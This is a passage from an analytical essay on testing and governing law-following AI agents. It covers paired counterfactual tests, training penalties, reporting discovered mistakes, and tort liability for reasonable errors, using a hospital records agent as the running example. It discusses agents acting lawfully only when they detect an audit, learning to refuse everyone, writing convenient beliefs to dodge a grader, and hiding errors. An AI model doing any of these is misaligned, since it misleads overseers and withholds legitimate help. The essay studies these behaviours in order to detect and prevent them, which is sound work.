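After an incident, investigators can rerun an agent with one detail changed. Testers can use the same method beforehand by building a test from pairs of requests that differ in only one detail.

| What differs | Example | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the agent can see | The date of birth on the consent form matches the patient's, or does not | Releases the file only if the dates match |
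| A fact the agent cannot discover | A real doctor and a perfect impostor provide identical evidence | Acts the same way both times |
| The quality of the evidence | A real doctor calls from a listed number, or writes from a free email account | Asks for more proof from the email sender |
| A sign that someone is watching | The request mentions an audit, or does not | Acts the same way both times |

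When a real doctor and a perfect impostor provide identical evidence, one release can pass the conduct standard and the other can fail it, although the agent made the same decision. Comparing a listed number with a free email account tests what matters under the reasonable-belief standard, because the emergency is real in both versions and only the grounds for believing in it change.

The audit pair addresses Hernandez Delgado's worry that agents may learn "performative compliance", behaving lawfully when they detect a test and differently when supervision weakens. The pair would catch an agent that reacts to the word "audit", but not one that recognises the whole exercise as a test. Hernandez Delgado therefore also recommends monitoring agents after deployment.

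When the right action differs between the two versions, the tester should give credit only if the agent gets both right. Suppose the form is valid in one version and invalid in the other. An agent that refuses every request gets half of the individual cases right but passes none of the pairs. An agent that releases files at random passes about a quarter of the pairs.

Hui and colleagues came close to this method by matching photographs that differed in their copyright notices. When they removed the notices in one variant, many models' violation rates rose substantially. The agents had lost their best evidence of what was lawful, so the increase doesn't show that they cared less about the law. When nothing shows whether a photograph is restricted, the careful response is to ask the user, but the test gave the agents no tool for doing so.

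### What different penalties might teach

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing otherwise identical agents trained under the three standards, so the claims below about how training would go are predictions.

Penalising reasonable mistakes pushes an agent towards refusing everyone, as in the earlier example of a hundred emergency calls, but how far depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for helping a real doctor, loses *L* points for sending a file to an impostor, and gets nothing for refusing. If 97% of the callers who pass its checks are genuine, releasing the file earns 0.97 − 0.03*L* points on average, which is better than refusing as long as *L* is below about 32. A moderate penalty would cause little needless refusal, while a very heavy one, or a scheme with no reward for helping, would teach the agent to refuse needlessly.

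A penalty could also help if the agent can find out more. It might discover that searching a hospital directory exposes some impostors, a check its developer had not thought of. This is a reason to let agents search for better evidence during training and to be slow to assume that a mistake was unavoidable.

If the developer doesn't penalize mistakes that look reasonable, the agent may learn to hold convenient beliefs. If the grader judges what the agent believed from its written reasoning, an agent that writes "the caller appears to be a genuine doctor" before each release will avoid penalties, and training will reinforce that sentence whether or not the evidence supports it. Mythos 5's belief that a real network was staged is an example of what this could look like, though nobody has shown that this kind of training produced it.

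The developer can reduce this danger by grading the evidence the agent had and the checks it made, both of which are in the logs. The agent then gains nothing by asserting that the caller was genuine. The developer should also penalise a release the agent made without checking, even if the caller turned out to be a real doctor.

The right correction also depends on the cause of the mistake. After a reasonable mistake, the agent's judgement may need no change, but the hospital should give it the missing information or a better tool. If the mistake was unreasonable, the hospital should retrain the agent or add a compulsory check. If the agent knowingly broke the law, the hospital should stop using it for that work until somebody finds out why.

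The two benchmarks offer some evidence about which corrections work. On the web-page task, telling Gemini 3 Pro to respect copyright reduced its violations from 39.6% to 10.0%. Every proprietary model also did better when the user told it *not* to worry about licences than when nobody mentioned them. Hui and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning copyright may have prompted those models to comply. This fits their finding that many violating agents had never looked at the notice, a fault that a reminder can easily correct.

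By contrast, Lichkovski and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant EU law and told it to comply, and its score barely changed. Supplying the law may do little for an agent that fails to apply it to the facts. The tests differ too much to support a general rule, so after any correction a hospital should rerun the failed cases and include some lawful requests, to check that the agent hasn't simply started refusing more.

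### When the agent discovers its mistake

An innocent mistake can turn into a knowing violation if the agent learns the truth and does nothing. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because a person who accidentally creates a danger must take reasonable steps to deal with it once he is aware of it.

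If the records agent learns an hour after the release that the caller was an impostor, it should first cancel any pending transfers to him and hold similar requests until someone has reviewed them. The hospital should also warn any other copies of the agent that are taking calls.

Next, the agent should report the mistake to someone who can act on it. It should include what it sent, to whom, what it believed and how it found out that it was wrong. The hospital may have its own deadlines. US health-privacy rules generally require it to tell the patient about a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. EU data-protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator. The hospital could lose much of that time if the report sits unread in the agent's log.

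The agent should then undo what it can without breaking another rule. It may disable a download link or ask the recipient to delete the file. It must not break into the recipient's computer to delete the file, however much that would help the patient. It should also leave its logs unchanged, because altering them would destroy the evidence that could clear it. If undoing the mistake would be irreversible or affect someone else, a human should decide.

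If training penalises an agent for every mistake it reports, and unreported mistakes usually escape notice, the agent has a reason to stay silent. Developers should give credit for prompt reports and treat concealment as a separate, serious failure. Kolt and colleagues include incident reporting among the institutional measures that could support law-following systems, and those reports will be more complete if agents have not learned to hide errors.

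### Who pays for a reasonable mistake

Tort law often makes people pay for harm they caused by an innocent mistake. In *Ranson v. Kitner* (1889), hunters in Illinois killed a dog that looked like a wolf. The jury awarded the dog's owner $50, and an appeals court upheld the award even though the hunters had acted in good faith. They were liable because they had meant to kill the animal in front of them. Similarly, a landowner who relies on a faulty map and cuts down trees on his neighbour's side of the boundary has trespassed, however carefully he read the map.

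Other claims fail if the mistake was reasonable.

| Claim | Does a reasonable mistake defeat it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass to land | Usually not | A company clears the wrong plot. |
| Taking or destroying another's property | Usually not | A buyer acquires a stolen laptop from an honest-looking shop. |
| Battery, where the defendant claims self-defence | Usually, in the United States | A shopkeeper shoots a policeman he takes for a rioter. |
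| Negligence | Yes, if the defendant also acted with reasonable care | A clerk sends a file to a very convincing impostor. |

The shopkeeper is from *Courvoisier v. Raymond* (1896), in which Colorado's highest court ordered a new trial because the jury should have considered whether his mistake was reasonable.

The patient in variant (b) may therefore have no claim against a careful hospital. She cannot sue under the federal health-privacy rules, and state laws on medical confidentiality differ. If negligence is her only claim, it fails when the hospital and everyone working for it took reasonable care. She could still sue the impostor if he is found.

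A court can also require payment for an act it considers justified. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove the ship against it. Minnesota's highest court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay for the damage. The case concerned the deliberate use of someone else's property, and courts may not extend it to private records. But it shows that a legislature could accept an agent's decision and still compensate the person who bore the loss.

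### Why the employer's liability complicates the verdict

An employer normally has to pay for harm an employee causes only if the employee committed a legal wrong. This is one of O'Keefe's reasons for giving AI agents legal duties. But if reasonable mistakes count as compliance, a victim could still have no claim even after a legislature has given agents those duties.

Suppose a ranch replaces its hunters with an AI agent that watches camera feeds and sets off lethal traps when it detects a wolf. It kills a neighbour's dog that any careful observer would have taken for a wolf. A human trapper would be liable under *Ranson*, and so would the ranch that employed him. If the agent counts as having "followed the law" because its belief was reasonable, the ranch can argue that the agent committed no wrong and that the ranch therefore owes nothing. The dog's owner would lose a claim because the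 ranch had replaced a person with a machine.

The verdict changes less in negligence. If a careful human clerk would have made the same mistake about the caller, the patient would have had no negligence claim even before the hospital bought the agent. Her lack of a remedy may be unfair, but the standard for AI agents did not cause it.

Either of O'Keefe's two ways of describing illegal acts by AI could preserve the dog owner's claim. A legislature could impose the ordinary tort duties on the agent, or a court could ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable. Either approach works only if the court applies the rule for that tort, under which a reasonable mistake about the dog is no defence. A statute on AI agents should therefore state that a finding that the agent followed the law does not defeat a claim for compensation.

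Proposed liability rules would not always give a claim to people harmed by an agent's reasonable mistake. O'Keefe and colleagues list several ways to hold developers, deployers and users liable for agents that are not law-following, from a duty of reasonable care to strict liability. They treat liability for a law-following agent that breaks the law as a separate question. They also cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some harms to third parties, but only if the model's conduct would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime in a human adult. The bill might therefore help the dog's owner, since killing the dog was an intentional tort, but leave the patient without a claim if the agent was careful.

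Lawmakers could go further and make deployers pay for every mistaken release, reasonable or not. The hospital chose to use the agent, saves money by doing so, and can spread the cost across all its patients. But applying that rule only to AI could push hospitals towards worse alternatives. Suppose human clerks wrongly release six files in every 10,000, three of them carelessly, while an agent wrongly releases four. The hospital would pay for three of the clerks' mistakes but all four of the agent's, so it might prefer the clerks even though they harm more patients. Making the hospital pay for every wrongful release, whoever made it, would remove that incentive.

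Someone must also have the money to compensate victims. Hernandez Delgado suggests attaching a separate pool of assets to an agent, such as a reserved share of its revenue, and letting courts order compensation from it. Spain and the United Kingdom already have investment funds that hold separate assets and can face claims without being legal persons. A pool would protect victims if the company behind the agent went bankrupt, but lawmakers would still have to decide which mistakes it covers.

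Insurance could serve the same purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues report in the workshop proceedings that some participants doubted it would make companies more careful, because insurance against cyberattacks seems not to have improved security much. Even if they are right, a patient with a valid claim still benefits if the hospital is insured.

When the government deploys the agent, immunity may block a claim even if everyone agrees the act was wrongful. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government for harm done by agents that are not law-following. That wording would not cover harm done by a careful agent that makes a reasonable mistake, because the agent would still count as law-following. Congress would need to base the right to sue on whether the act was unlawful. Courts can also repair some harms without awarding money. If a benefits agent reasonably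 but wrongly concludes that a claimant has died and stops her payments, a court or the agency can cancel the decision and restore the payments without finding anyone at fault.
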